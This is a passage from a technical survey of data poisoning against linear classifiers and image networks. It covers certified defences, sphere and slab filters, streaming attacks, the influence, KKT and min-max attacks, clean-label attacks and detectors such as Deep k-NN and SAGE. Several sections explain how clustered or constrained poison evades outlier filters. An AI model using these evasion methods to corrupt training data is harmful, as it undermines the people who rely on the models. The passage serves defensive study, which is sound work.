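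The loss under the collected attack nearly matches the certificate, and the proof uses the concept of regret from online learning. An algorithm's regret is its total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single model chosen with hindsight. Steinhardt's team prove that a model trained on the clean data plus the collected attack has a loss within Regret(εn)/(εn) of the certificate. For their algorithm, this average regret falls at least as fast as about 1/√(εn), so the gap closes as the dataset grows. The loss in this result includes the loss on the poison, so the damage to clean data may still be smaller than the certificate, as in the one-feature example.

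### Images resist and text does not

In the first experiments, the defender knew the true class centroids, which poisoned data can't shift. No real defender knows these exactly, but the researchers reasoned that an attack that succeeds even against this defender is cause for worry.

The researchers used two image datasets. MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 training images of the digits 1 and 7. Dogfish has 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 numbers from a pretrained neural network. With 30% poison, the certified error was 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish, and no attack that they tried pushed the test error above 4% on either. Earlier attacks had succeeded on both datasets when there was no filter. The models fitted the permitted poison almost perfectly, apparently because they could do so without misclassifying the clean data.

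On MNIST-1-7, most of the poisoned points in the strongest attack were close to a single point on the edge of the feasible set. They deviated about as far as the filter allowed, and at that distance they did little harm.

Text was much easier to attack. The IMDB dataset has 25,000 film reviews, and a classifier uses counts of 89,527 different words to sort them into positive and negative. Adding 3% poison, or 750 reviews, raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though every poisoned review passed a filter built on the true centroids. Koh and colleagues later reached 29% with the same share of poison. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the large number of irrelevant words. Each one enlarges the feasible set without moving the two classes farther apart.

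The certificates for text are also much looser. A real document can't contain half a word, but the calculation of the upper limit allows fractions, so it gives the attacker more freedom than a real one would have. Rounding the attack to whole words then weakens it. A high certified error on text therefore doesn't prove that the data are vulnerable, although the successful attack on IMDB does prove this for that dataset.

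Even a low certified error gives little protection to any single prediction, because an attacker who can cause 7% error may be able to choose which inputs make up the 7%. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives lower and upper bounds on how many training labels an attacker must change to alter one chosen prediction. Such an attack doesn't alter the length of any input. To find the upper bound, the method trains a classifier on the original data plus many copies of the chosen input with the label the attacker wants. If the classifier gives the input that label, the bound is the number of original examples it misclassifies, because changing their labels would make the classifier fit the training data perfectly.

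### When the poison moves the filter

A real defender has to estimate the centroids from the data, including the poison. With only this change, 30% poison raised the error on MNIST-1-7 from about 1% to 40%, and on Dogfish from about 1% to 22%. The certified figures of 7% and 10% no longer applied, because they hold only for a fixed filter.

Poison can move the sphere filter by shifting the estimated centroid. Suppose each class has half of the clean data and the attacker gives all the poison the same label. The class with that label then has 30 poisoned examples for every 50 clean ones, so poison makes up 37.5% of it. If all the poison sits at one point, the estimated centroid moves 37.5% of the way towards it. The poison is then 62.5% of its original distance from the estimated centroid, so a sphere of radius r lets in poison up to 1.6r from the true centroid.

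The slab filter can fail completely because the poison changes the slab's direction as well as its position. For example, suppose the true centroids of the positive and negative classes are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the attacker places all the poison at (−2, 2.65) and labels it positive. Measured with the true centroids, the poison is 3 units from the positive centroid along the line between the classes, which are only 2 units apart. But including the poison moves the positive centroid to about (−0.13, 0.99). The line from this new centroid to the poison is at right angles to the new line between the class centroids, so the poison's slab score is zero and it passes however tight the threshold is.

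The sphere filter still limits this trick. The poison in the example is 2.5 units from the new centroid, which a sphere might easily allow in data with many features. With 5% poison, the attacker would have to move the poison about 7.5 units sideways to get the same slab score of zero, and with 3% nearly 10 units. Beyond some distance, the sphere filter rejects it. This fits the finding that MNIST-1-7 stayed safe when the poisoned share was 5% or less, with a worst-case training loss of 0.12. Steinhardt and colleagues report similar results for Dogfish.

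Koh and colleagues isolated the effect with a different attack on MNIST-1-7, again with 30% poison. The error rate rose by 1.1 percentage points when they optimized the poison against the filter's original position, and by 7.5 points when they updated the filter as the poison moved it. At 3% poison, the share that mainly concerned them, the centroids barely moved.

The certificates for a moving filter are less reliable than those for a fixed one. The worst attack uses up to four distinct points, and the calculation has to cover every way of dividing the poison among them. The researchers sampled these divisions at random, so they may have missed the worst one. The certificate is also no longer guaranteed to be close to the damage an actual attack can do.

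A defender can avoid the problem by computing the centroids from a small set of trusted examples. The filter then stays fixed, and an attacker can only do damage with poisoned points that pass it.

### Why datasets differ

That damage varies widely from one dataset to another. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, tested four leading attacks on linear classifiers with 3% poison and no filter. The attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, but the most damaging attack on each dataset raised the error by anywhere from 2.4 to more than 30 percentage points.

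To explain the range, they look at the data along a single direction, the weight vector w of a model trained on clean data. Along this direction they measure three things:

- separation, the distance between the two class means of wᵀx;
- standard deviation, the spread of wᵀx within the classes;
- size, the difference between the largest and smallest values of wᵀx in the permitted set.

The permitted set is everything the attacker may add, given the filter and the constraints of the data, such as pixel values having to lie between 0 and 1. Dividing the separation by each of the other two quantities gives ratios that are comparable across datasets.

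| Dataset | Increase in error (points) | Separation / standard deviation | Separation / size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 against 9 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 against 9 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (emails) | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

On IMDB, the first ratio is 2.57 and the second only 0.002.

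Steinhardt's formula shows why size matters. If we put the clean model into U, the first term is its ordinary loss and the second is ε times the worst loss in the permitted set. For the hinge loss, Suya and colleagues bound the second term by ε(1 + size). If the size along w is large, a filter that halves it roughly halves this bound. Shrinking the set in directions the model ignores does not reduce the bound.

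Separation and spread matter because they determine how many clean examples lie near the boundary. Suya's team solved a simple case exactly, with one feature, two bell-shaped classes and poison confined to an interval. The best attack puts all its points at the two ends of the interval, with the wrong labels. It either shifts the boundary or reverses the classifier's direction, which turns nearly all correct answers into wrong ones if the classes are well apart. Shifting the boundary by one standard deviation raises the error from 0.1% to 1.1% if the class means are six standard deviations apart, and from 16% to 26% if they are only two apart. Reversing the direction is also harder when the classes are well separated, because the reversed classifier has a much larger loss on the clean data.

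Suya and colleagues also changed one factor directly. They let the poisoned MNIST images have pixel values of up to 10 instead of 1, which made the permitted set much larger without changing the clean data. Poisoning then increased the error by 15.6 points instead of 2.4. Such images couldn't exist in practice, but the test is fairly good evidence that the size of the set itself matters. The corresponding test of separation didn't isolate that factor as well, because changing the data changed both ratios. The researchers say their results show a correlation but do not establish a cause.

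The ratios in the table also have a weakness. They use only test examples that the clean model classified correctly, which makes the pattern look tidier. On all test examples, Adult's first ratio falls from 9.65 to 1.45, below IMDB's 1.95, although attacks on Adult do little. The researchers justify the choice on the grounds that Adult's error is already 21.5% without poison and they want to explain the additional errors.

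In the same study, adding the sphere and slab filters reduced the increase in error on Enron from 31.9 to 25.6 points, which still leaves the classifier close to useless as a spam filter. On Dogfish, the increase fell from 8.7 points to 4.3. On MNIST-1-7, where the researchers used 10% poison because 3% did so little, it fell from 7.7 points to 1.0. On all three datasets, the separation relative to size went up, while the separation relative to spread stayed the same.

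The filters were therefore least useful on the dataset where they were most needed. They also doubled the error on MNIST-1-7 when there was no poison, from 1.2% to 2.4%. With 3% poison and no filters, the error was only 3.6%, so a defender who expected small attacks might reasonably leave the filters out. The doubling also suggests that Steinhardt's assumption about discarded clean examples isn't quite harmless, even on an easy dataset.

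Better features may help more than a tighter filter. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using features from a series of neural networks. As the networks improved, both ratios rose and the attacks did less damage.

### Data that arrive in a stream

So far the defender has trained on all the data at once, and the clean examples have limited how far the poisoned ones could move the model. Many systems instead update their model one example at a time. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, by Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, shows that a simple limit on length is much weaker in this setting.

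The model under attack is logistic regression, a linear classifier with a smoother loss than the hinge. As with the hinge loss, each new example moves the weights in the direction yx. The attacker knows the whole stream, can insert examples anywhere in it, and wants the final model to match a target θ*. The filter discards any example x whose norm exceeds R.

At each step, the attacker adds an example that points from the current weights towards θ*. A ball around the origin contains vectors in every direction, so a suitable example always passes the filter. Each example removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, so the number needed to get within δ of θ* grows only with log(1/δ). This holds for any R. If each example removes 5% of the distance, 90 examples take the model 99% of the way. A smaller R slows the attack but also removes more clean data, and when R is already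 small, halving it only about doubles the number of examples needed.

Filters centred on the class centroids can do better, provided the defender computes the centroids from clean data. The result depends on whether the feasible set contains the origin. If it does, it also contains short vectors in every direction, and the simple attack works quickly. A tight enough filter may permit only examples that push the model away from the attacker's target, in which case no number of them will get it there. Wang and colleagues prove conditions of this kind for both the distance-to-centroid filter (the sphere filter with an added length limit) and the slab filter.

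In experiments on four datasets, they tried to reverse the classifier with 80 to 200 poisoned examples. The slab filter often stayed in the range where no attack can succeed while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean data, but the length filter never did. The slab filter also gave the best results against a weaker attacker, who could poison only 10% of the stream at positions fixed in advance. Thresholds that kept 70% or 90% of the data usually worked best against this attacker, because looser ones let the attack proceed quickly and tighter ones left the model too few clean examples.

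The difficulty of the task mattered here as well, as Wang and colleagues illustrate with two extreme cases. In both, no example may have a norm greater than 1, and the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. If the data have a single feature that always gives the right answer, the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples. If there are 10,000 features and each clean example contains just one of them, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

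The second result is possible because a vector of length 1 can spread across many features. The poisoned example puts −1/√1,000 on each of 1,000 features. Each weight changes slightly, but the sum of the weights falls by at least 15.8, whereas a clean example raises it by at most 0.52. So one poisoned example can cancel the effect of about 30 clean examples of the same length.

A length limit still has some value in a stream. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) computes certificates for linear classifiers against an attacker who watches the model and adapts each poisoned example to it. Earlier certificates, including Steinhardt's, assume that the attacker poisons the dataset once, before training. In the new setting, the permitted examples again fill a ball of radius 1, but each arriving example is poisoned only with a fixed probability ε, and the training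 rule shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

Those two conditions prevent the runaway attack. If the shrinkage has strength σ, the poison can directly contribute at most ε/σ, on average, to the length of the weight vector in the long run. This is the streaming counterpart of the limit for support vector machines trained on a fixed dataset. Bose and colleagues tested poison shares of 1% to 5% on three image datasets, and the attacks they tried always did less damage than the certificates allowed. They also trained simple linear models to predict how people would rate a chatbot's answers for helpfulness and correctness. A poor choice of learning rate and shrinkage left these models vulnerable even though no poisoned example could exceed the length limit.

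## Five anomaly detectors tested against coordinated poison

An attacker who knows about a filter can choose poison that passes it. Koh and colleagues tested how much damage such poison can do to linear support vector machines, using 3% poisoned data and five filters, each based on a different outlier score. Older attacks did badly against these filters, but new attacks designed to evade all five raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%.

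### The scores and the contest

The defender calculates each score from the whole training set, poison included:

- Centroid distance is the score behind the sphere filter.
- The slab score, from the slab filter, counts only distance along the line between the class centroids.
- Training loss, ℓ(θ̂; x, y), measures how badly an example fits a model θ̂ that the defender has trained on all the data without filtering.
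- Distance from a low-rank subspace, ‖x − VVᵀx‖, is the length of the part of x that lies outside the main directions of the data. The columns of V are the smallest set of directions that together account for 95% of the data's total squared length.
- Neighbour distance is the distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbour.

The last score resembles the one Paudice and colleagues used, but they measured distance only to examples that someone had checked. Here the neighbours may be poisoned too.

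The defender picks one of five anomaly scores, discards the 5% of each class that scores highest, and trains on the rest. The attacker may add three examples for every 100 clean ones, and knows the clean training data, the test examples and the training procedure, but not which score the defender will use. Koh's team therefore ran every attack against each filter separately and judged the attack by the lowest error it caused across the five.

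The tests used the two image datasets and the film reviews from the earlier work on certificates, plus Enron, a set of 4,137 training emails, each represented by its counts of 5,116 words. On Enron, 3% poison is about 124 emails. A poisoned email must have whole-number word counts, but the words needn't form sentences, so a reader might well notice something odd. The study assumes there is too much data for anyone to read.

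### How earlier attacks fared

None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried could get past these filters and do serious damage. The most popular kind works like the optimal attack described earlier. Its original form doesn't account for filters, so its poison would be trivial to detect. They modified it to move each poisoned example back, after every step, to the nearest point that the centroid and slab filters permit. Even with this change, it never raised the error on Enron above 10%.

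Steinhardt's attack, which repeatedly adds the permitted example with the highest loss, reached 10.0% error against the training-loss filter. Flipping the labels of real emails raised the error by just about two percentage points, even though the attacker could choose emails from the test set and had to evade only the centroid filter.

An error of 10% is still more than three times the clean rate, so the filters didn't make these attacks harmless. But the result supports the observation behind outlier filtering, that at least one detector tends to flag poison built without regard to detection.

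### Clusters and constraints

Three of the scores are vulnerable because a small group of poisoned examples can change what counts as normal. Neighbour distance is the clearest case. A single email far from all others has a high score, but if the attacker puts six copies of it in the training set, each copy has five neighbours at distance zero and scores lower than almost any genuine email.

Something similar can happen with the low-rank subspace. Suppose all examples have the same length, and the attacker makes 3% of the data poison, all placed at one point in a direction in which the clean data have no component. That direction now accounts for about 3% of the total squared length. In data with thousands of features, few directions are likely to account for more, so the defender will probably include it in the subspace, and the poison will then score close to zero.

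Clustering the poisoned examples also helps the attacker evade the training-loss filter. Fitting one strange example reduces a model's total loss only a little, but fitting 60 identical ones reduces it much more. The poisoned examples then have low loss under the same model that the defender uses to look for them.

Centroid distance and the slab score are harder to shift, because 3% poison barely moves the centroids. For these two scores, Koh and colleagues wrote the filter into the attacker's problem as a constraint:

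choose P to maximize L(test data, θ̂), with every example in P inside the feasible set

Here θ̂ is the model trained on the clean data plus the poison P. The attacker now looks for the most harmful point within the threshold rather than overall. The attacker can calculate the feasible set once, from the clean data, and still succeed.

Word counts must be whole numbers, but the optimization produces fractional ones. The attacker therefore rounds each count up or down at random, so that 0.1 becomes 1 a tenth of the time. This preserves the average but makes the vector longer. A vector with 1,000 entries of 0.1 has length 3.2, but after rounding it has about 100 entries of 1 and a length of about 10. A poisoned email that was inside the threshold may end up far outside it. Koh's team dealt with this by limiting the expected squared length after rounding, which raised the error on Enron by a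 few percentage points. Rounding also scatters the cluster, so they used each rounded email two or three times.

### Two points are enough

Putting all the poison in a few places might have made it less effective. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common models, it doesn't have to. Consider a two-class support vector machine or a logistic regression, and a fixed feasible set that is convex within each class, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If an attacker can produce some model with m poisoned examples, then the same model can result from at most m examples placed at just two distinct points, one per class. (The theorem allows fractional numbers of copies.)

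The proof uses the fact that training stops where the gradient of the whole objective is zero. With a penalty on large weights, only one model satisfies this condition. Two sets of poison therefore produce the same model if their gradients at that model have the same sum.

For the hinge loss, an example that violates the margin has gradient −yx. The attacker can therefore replace all such poisoned examples with label +1 with copies of their average without changing their total gradient. For instance, examples at (1, 3) and (3, 5) become two copies of (2, 4), which still sum to (4, 8). The average is still in the feasible set because the set is convex, and it still violates the margin because the margin is linear in x. The same replacement works for label −1, and the attacker can drop any poisoned example whose gradient is zero.

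In logistic regression, examples that the model fits badly have more weight in the gradient, so the proof uses a weighted average and also has to show that the weighting never requires more copies than before. For a support vector machine with k classes, k(k − 1) distinct points are enough, which is 90 for the ten digits.

The centroid, slab, loss and subspace filters all have convex feasible sets. The neighbour filter generally doesn't, but repeated points pass it anyway. The theorem assumes the feasible set is fixed, but in practice it changes when the attacker rearranges the poison. Koh and colleagues argue that gathering the poison together usually makes it easier to get past the filters, which is plausible for the reasons above but isn't part of the proof.

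A defender could delete repeated examples, but the attacker can get around this by adding a little random noise to each copy. The copies still cluster tightly enough for the attack to work.

### What the new attacks achieved

Koh and colleagues based three attacks on these ideas. The influence attack is an improved gradient attack that optimizes only two points. The other two begin by choosing a decoy, a model that does badly on the test data but reasonably well on the clean training data. To find decoys, the attacker takes test examples that the clean model already handles poorly, flips their labels, and trains a model on the clean data plus several copies of these relabelled examples.

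The KKT attack, named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions of optimization theory, then looks for two permitted points whose gradients cancel those of the clean data and the penalty at the decoy. If the gradients cancel exactly, the defender's training will end at the decoy. The min-max attack adds to Steinhardt's attack the constraint that each poisoned example must have low loss under the decoy. As the defender's model moves towards the decoy, its loss on these examples becomes low, so the training-loss filter lets them through.

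| Attack, 3% poison | Enron error | IMDB error | Time to reach 17% on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.9% | 11.9% | – |
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The influence attack did somewhat better, at a little over 20%, when the researchers updated the feasible set as the poison moved. With only 1% poison, it still raised the error on Enron to 13%.

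The attacks did less damage on the image datasets. On Dogfish, the influence attack raised the error from 1% to 5% with 1% poison and to 8% with 3% poison. It had no noticeable effect on MNIST-1-7, which is consistent with the certificates for that dataset. On all ten digits, the min-max attack raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7%.

The filters also differed in how much they limited the attacker. The neighbour and subspace filters made no difference to the results. The slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points on every dataset, and the training-loss filter did the same on Enron. Koh and colleagues call the centroid filter essential, because an attacker can change the model arbitrarily if nothing limits a point's distance from the centroid. This limit did more than the more elaborate detectors, although an attacker could still do severe damage within it on text data.

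Koh's team never combined all five filters, but doing so would probably have helped little because they had designed the poison to pass each one. In the tests by Suya and colleagues described earlier, the centroid and slab filters together also gave little protection on the Enron dataset.

In the min-max attack on Enron, three poisoned emails per 100 clean ones caused about 21 extra errors per 100 test emails. This was possible because support vector machines minimize the hinge loss, which has no upper limit, so one example far on the wrong side of the boundary can outweigh many small errors on clean data. If a defender could instead find the model with the fewest training errors, three poisoned emails could cause at most three extra errors on the 100 clean ones, since the defender could keep the clean model and accept three mistakes on the poison. Finding that model is generally intractable,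 which is why support vector machines use the hinge loss. Koh and colleagues suggest trying bounded losses, but these are harder to optimize, and an attacker might steer training into a poor local minimum.

### Stronger regularization can make things worse

Regularization, the penalty on large weights, limits how much any one example can change a model. Koh and colleagues found that strengthening it alongside a distance bound can nevertheless increase the test error under attack. They prepared poison for Enron assuming a penalty strength λ of 0.09, then varied the defender's actual λ from 0.009 to 0.9. With the centroid filter in place, the test error generally rose as λ increased. The filter removed the same examples at every setting, so the increase came from the training.

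Their explanation is that a heavily regularized model can't fit both the clean and the poisoned examples, whereas a more flexible one may fit both. Suppose the clean examples of the two classes sit at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the attacker adds three examples per 100 at (−40, 40), labelled +1. (In real data, such distances would pass the filter only if other features varied enough to make them ordinary.) With very weak regularization, training ends at the weights (1, 1.025), which classify every clean and poisoned example correctly, so the poison does no harm.

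With very strong regularization, the weights are so small that every example violates the margin. The trained weights are then proportional to the sum of yx over all the data. For 100 clean examples, the first weight is proportional to 100 − 3 × 40, or −20, so the model misclassifies every clean example. Raising λ reduces the poison's direct contribution to the weights and the clean examples' contribution by the same factor.

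The effect wasn't uniform. Stronger regularization sometimes made the training-loss filter more effective, because the poison no longer fitted the changed model as well.

In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) viewed regularization more favourably. They tested logistic regression on three pairs of image classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs. The defender has 5,000 training examples and a separate trusted set of 500 or 1,000, and chooses the regularization strength λ that minimizes the error on the trusted set. The attacker also knows the trusted set, and can replace up to 35% of the training data with any images that have valid pixel values.

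The attacks were very effective when the defender used no regularization or a λ chosen for clean data, but they raised the error only moderately when the defender chose λ on the trusted set. The best λ increased with the amount of poison and then levelled off. A very large fixed λ also limited the damage, but made the model less accurate when there was no attack. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that testing with a fixed λ makes regularization look less effective than it is.

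They also say that the result can't be compared directly with Koh's because the threat models differ. The two findings are compatible, though. A defender with trusted examples would notice if a larger λ increased the error on them, and would choose a smaller one. Without such examples, the defender can't reliably tell whether more regularization is helping.

### Does the attacker know too much?

Koh and colleagues accept that a real attacker may know less than the one they model, but cite the usual principle that a defence should hold up against a well-informed attacker. They add that an attacker may know the test inputs because the attacker chose them, for instance to get one website's false stories classified as real news.

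The second answer fits targeted attacks better than it fits these experiments, where the attacker wants to raise the error on ordinary data and has no obvious way to know which examples the defender will test on. All three attacks use the test set, either to calculate gradients or to construct decoys. Suya and colleagues found that this can greatly exaggerate the damage. In their tests on Dogfish, with 3% poison and no filter, the model got 31.8% of the test examples wrong but only 6.5% of the clean training examples. They attribute the gap to Dogfish having few examples and many features, which let the attack overfit to the test set. An attacker without access to the test set would presumably do much less harm on Dogfish.

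Koh's team ran tests on Enron in which the attacker was wrong about the training procedure. When the defender used a λ of 0.009 instead of 0.09, the influence attack achieved less than 10% error against the centroid filter, but the min-max attack still reached 22%. In two further tests, the defender made only one pass over the data or used the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss. The attacks remained effective against every filter except the training-loss filter, which reduced the damage considerably. That filter depends on the defender's exact model, so an attacker who guesses the model wrongly can't be sure the poison will fit the real one.

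The distance filters offer no such advantage, since their scores don't depend on the model. To evade them, an attacker needs only rough estimates of the centroids and the threshold, and can leave a margin for error. In the regression experiments described earlier, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave the attacker no knowledge of the defence, and most of the defences still failed once the attacker preferred inconspicuous points.

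In all of these tests, however, the attacker had the clean training data. The tests don't measure how much damage an attacker could do with only a substitute sample, which is probably the more common situation.

### Whether a better detector would help

Koh and colleagues are sceptical of replacing these fairly crude scores with a detailed learned model of clean data. They argue that for many natural distributions, even a perfect model couldn't stop an attacker from substantially shifting the data's statistics.

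The earlier example with 10,000 independent features shows why. If each feature follows the same bell curve around zero, the probability density at a point depends only on the point's length, so even a filter based on the exact density is a norm filter. It would accept the poison in that example, which puts all its length into one feature but has the same density as a typical clean point. A check on individual features would catch this attack, but the attacker could then spread the same length over many features.

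## Clean-label image poisons: filtering by distance in a network's features

In the email experiments, an attacker could use any word counts that passed the filter. In a clean-label attack on images, the attacker has much less freedom, because each colour value of a photograph may typically change by at most 8 or 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

A norm filter on the pixels can detect almost nothing. Most of these studies use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values. If the values run from 0 to 1, changing every one by 16/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of only 3.5. A uniform mid-grey image has a norm of 27.7 and one a fifth darker has a norm of 22.2, so ordinary differences in brightness affect the norm more than the attacker can. A defender therefore has to look for deviations in the network's features.

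### Frogs among the aeroplanes

The first attack of this kind was feature collision. Suppose an attacker wants one photograph of an aeroplane classified as a frog. They take ordinary frog photographs and adjust the pixels slightly until a pretrained network represents each one almost the same way as the aeroplane. The victim keeps the network fixed and trains a new last layer on data that include these frogs. To label them correctly, the layer has to classify the region of representation space around them as "frog", and that region includes the aeroplane.

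A later version, Convex Polytope, places several poisons around the target instead of on top of it. A linear classifier that labels all of them as frogs must also label every point between them as a frog, so the attack can succeed even if the victim's network represents the images a little differently from the attacker's. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the attack succeeded half the time against networks unfamiliar to the attacker when 1% of the data was poisoned.

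The collision that makes these attacks work also leaves each poisoned frog among aeroplanes. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, based a filter on this:

1. Compute the network's representation of every training image.
2. For each image, find the k other images with the nearest representations.
3. Find the most common label among those neighbours.
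4. Discard the image if its own label is different.

The choice of k matters because the poisons are also close to one another. With 50 poisons and k = 60, a poisoned frog may have the other 49 poisoned frogs and 11 aeroplanes as neighbours, so the filter keeps it. With k = 101, the aeroplanes outnumber the poisons by 52 to 49 and the filter discards it. In general, k should be more than twice the number of poisons. The defender doesn't know that number, but Peri and colleagues found that setting k to between one and two times the size of a class worked well. With much larger values, the filter discarded too many clean images.

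Deep k-NN caught 799 of the 800 feature-collision poisons in 16 sets of 50, and discarded 0.6% of the clean images. A filter that removed the 1% of each class farthest from its centroid in the representation caught 395 of the same poisons. One per cent of a CIFAR-10 class is 50 images, the number of poisons in each set, so this filter would have caught them all if they had been the farthest images from the centroid, but many clean images were evidently farther out.

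Against 102 sets of five Convex Polytope poisons, Deep k-NN caught all 510 poisons and centroid distance caught 509, though centroid distance discarded 9.1% of the clean images and Deep k-NN only 4.3%. Peri and colleagues were surprised that centroid distance did so much better than in the first test. It may have improved because the networks in this test were about 94% accurate, compared with 75% in the first, and probably grouped each class more tightly.

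Peri's team warned that the filter relies on the clustering these two attacks produce. The filter also needs enough clean images of the target's class. When that class was less than about 70% as large as the others, the filter became less reliable, but duplicating that class's images before filtering solved the problem.

### What it costs to catch every poison

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, strengthened the attack by keeping the target near the centre of the surrounding poisons. They tested both filters on a victim who trains the last layer on 500 images, 50 from each class. The attacker makes poisons from ship photographs so that the model classifies a particular frog photograph as a ship.

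| Poisons | Filter | Images removed | Poisons caught | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 0 | 0 | 42.5% |
| 5 | Centroid distance | 50 | 5.0 | 0.25% |
| 5 | Deep k-NN, k = 10 | 26 | 5.0 | 0% |
| 10 | None | 0 | 0 | 57.75% |
| 10 | Centroid distance | 50 | 5.0 | 37.5% |
| 10 | Centroid distance | 90 | 9.0 | 3% |
| 10 | Deep k-NN, k = 22 | 31 | 9.9 | 0.25% |

Centroid distance ranked the poisons almost perfectly. The filter caught one poison when it removed one image per class, two when it removed two, and so on up to nine, so these poisons were the farthest images from their class centroid. The table also shows many clean images removed, because the filter took the same share of every class. In the five-poison test, 45 of the 50 images removed belonged to the nine classes that contained no poison. A defender who knew which class to check would have removed almost no clean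 images.

The ranking works only if the poisons are a minority of their class. With 25 poisons, half the ships were poisoned, so the centroid was presumably about midway between the poisoned and clean ships, and distance from it could no longer separate them. Removing 40% of the data by centroid distance then reduced the attack's success only from 75% to 70%.

Deep k-NN works better against extra poisons if k increases too, but it fails in most cases when the poisons outnumber the clean images of the target's class. It is also less effective when the target belongs to none of the classes in the training data. When Aghakhani and colleagues used photographs of flowers as targets, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time with k = 50, because the poisons were no longer inside a cluster of some other class. Stopping the attack completely required k above 150, which removed more than 70 of the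 500 images, 45 of them clean.

The attacker in these tests did not know about the filters. Aghakhani's team point out that an attacker who knew about them could weaken both by adding poisons close to the existing ones, much as Koh's attackers did with copied emails.

### Poisons that match a direction

Feature collision assumes a fixed network. If the victim trains the whole network from scratch, the representation keeps changing, so a collision planned in advance may not last. In *Witches' Brew*, the attacker instead works out which gradient would teach the model the wrong label for the target, then alters other images so that their combined gradient points in the same direction.

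The attacker maximizes the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which depends on the angle between them and not their lengths, so the objective doesn't require an unusually large gradient. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this attack succeeded about 91% of the time on a standard network. When the objective also included length, success fell to 61%.

This helps explain why the outlier filter mentioned at the start did little better than chance. In the representation, the poisons were about as far from their class centroid as clean images were, and they did not collide with the target. When the filter removed 1,000 images instead of 500, it caught 467 poisons, compared with the 400 expected by chance.

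The test was hard for the filter, however, because the attacker had poisoned 4% of the dataset, or 2,000 images, all in one class of 5,000. Two fifths of the images that determined the centroid were therefore poisoned. (Judging by the counts, the filter removed 10% and then 20% of that class, not of all CIFAR-10.) The attack also works with 1% poison, or a tenth of one class, so a fairer test would have used that amount.

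Later tests of Deep k-NN did use 1%, and it still missed most of these poisons. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, report that it caught 31 of 500 and also flagged 464 clean images. It caught 431 of 500 Bullseye Polytope poisons, but the attack still succeeded 25% of the time. They set k to 500, but under Peri's rule it should have been more than 1,000 for 500 poisons, so the Bullseye result may understate how well the filter can work. Han and colleagues set k to the size of a class and caught between 19 and 56 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons, depending on how much the attacker could change each image.

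Oddly, both studies found that the gradient-matching attack mostly failed after this filtering. In Han's tests, its success rate fell from 75–100% to 5–10%. The filter may have happened to catch the most influential poisons. However, the defended and undefended models probably differed in some other aspect of training, so the fall in attack success is weak evidence for the filter. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell by about five percentage points, far more than removing some 200 of 50,000 images should cause. At the smallest perturbation size, another filter in the same comparison caught only 24 poisons, yet accuracy and attack success again fell sharply.

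Han and colleagues' own method, SAGE, can find these poisons even when they are not far from the centre. The defender needs 22 verified images, two clean ones from each class and two confirmed poisons. For every other image, SAGE weights these 22 according to the cosine similarity between their representations and that image's, and discards the image if the two poisons get at least half of the total weight. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisons on average in every test of targeted attacks, while discarding less than 2% of the data. The poisons' representations evidently point in similar directions, whatever their distance from those of the clean images.

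SAGE requires the defender to have already caught two poisons from the current attack. It was also less thorough on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, where it found about half of the poisons and reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 30% to 10%. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to make the remaining poisons less similar to the confirmed ones, or more similar to clean images.

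### Too close to the wrong class

A defence can check whether an image is suspiciously close to another class instead of measuring how far it is from its own. The clearest example is Beta Poisoning, the indiscriminate attack mentioned at the start. Its poisons lie close together near the mean of the class they imitate but carry another class's label, so it isn't a clean-label attack.

One of the four defences in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* reverses the usual rule and flags an image if its average distance to its neighbours is too small. Another flags images of one class that lie within a set distance of the other class's mean. With 20% poison, both separated poisoned from clean images perfectly on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. A third defence, which compares the majority label among an image's nearest neighbours with that in a wider neighbourhood,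 caught nearly all the poisons, but more than a third of the images it flagged were clean.

The perfect scores come from thresholds chosen to give the best result, and a defender couldn't choose them that way without knowing which images were poisoned. The rule based on the other class's mean also assumes that the defender knows which class the attacker imitated. The researchers designed all four defences for this one attack and left attempts to evade them to future work.

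*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) applies a similar idea to clean-label attacks. Its filter runs each image through a pretrained network and records the mean and variance of every channel at each batch normalization layer (a layer that rescales activations). Together these numbers form the image's "characteristic vector". The filter calculates the same statistics for each class as a whole, then discards any image whose vector is closer to another class than to its own. It measures closeness by angle, so it doesn't use a limit on length either.

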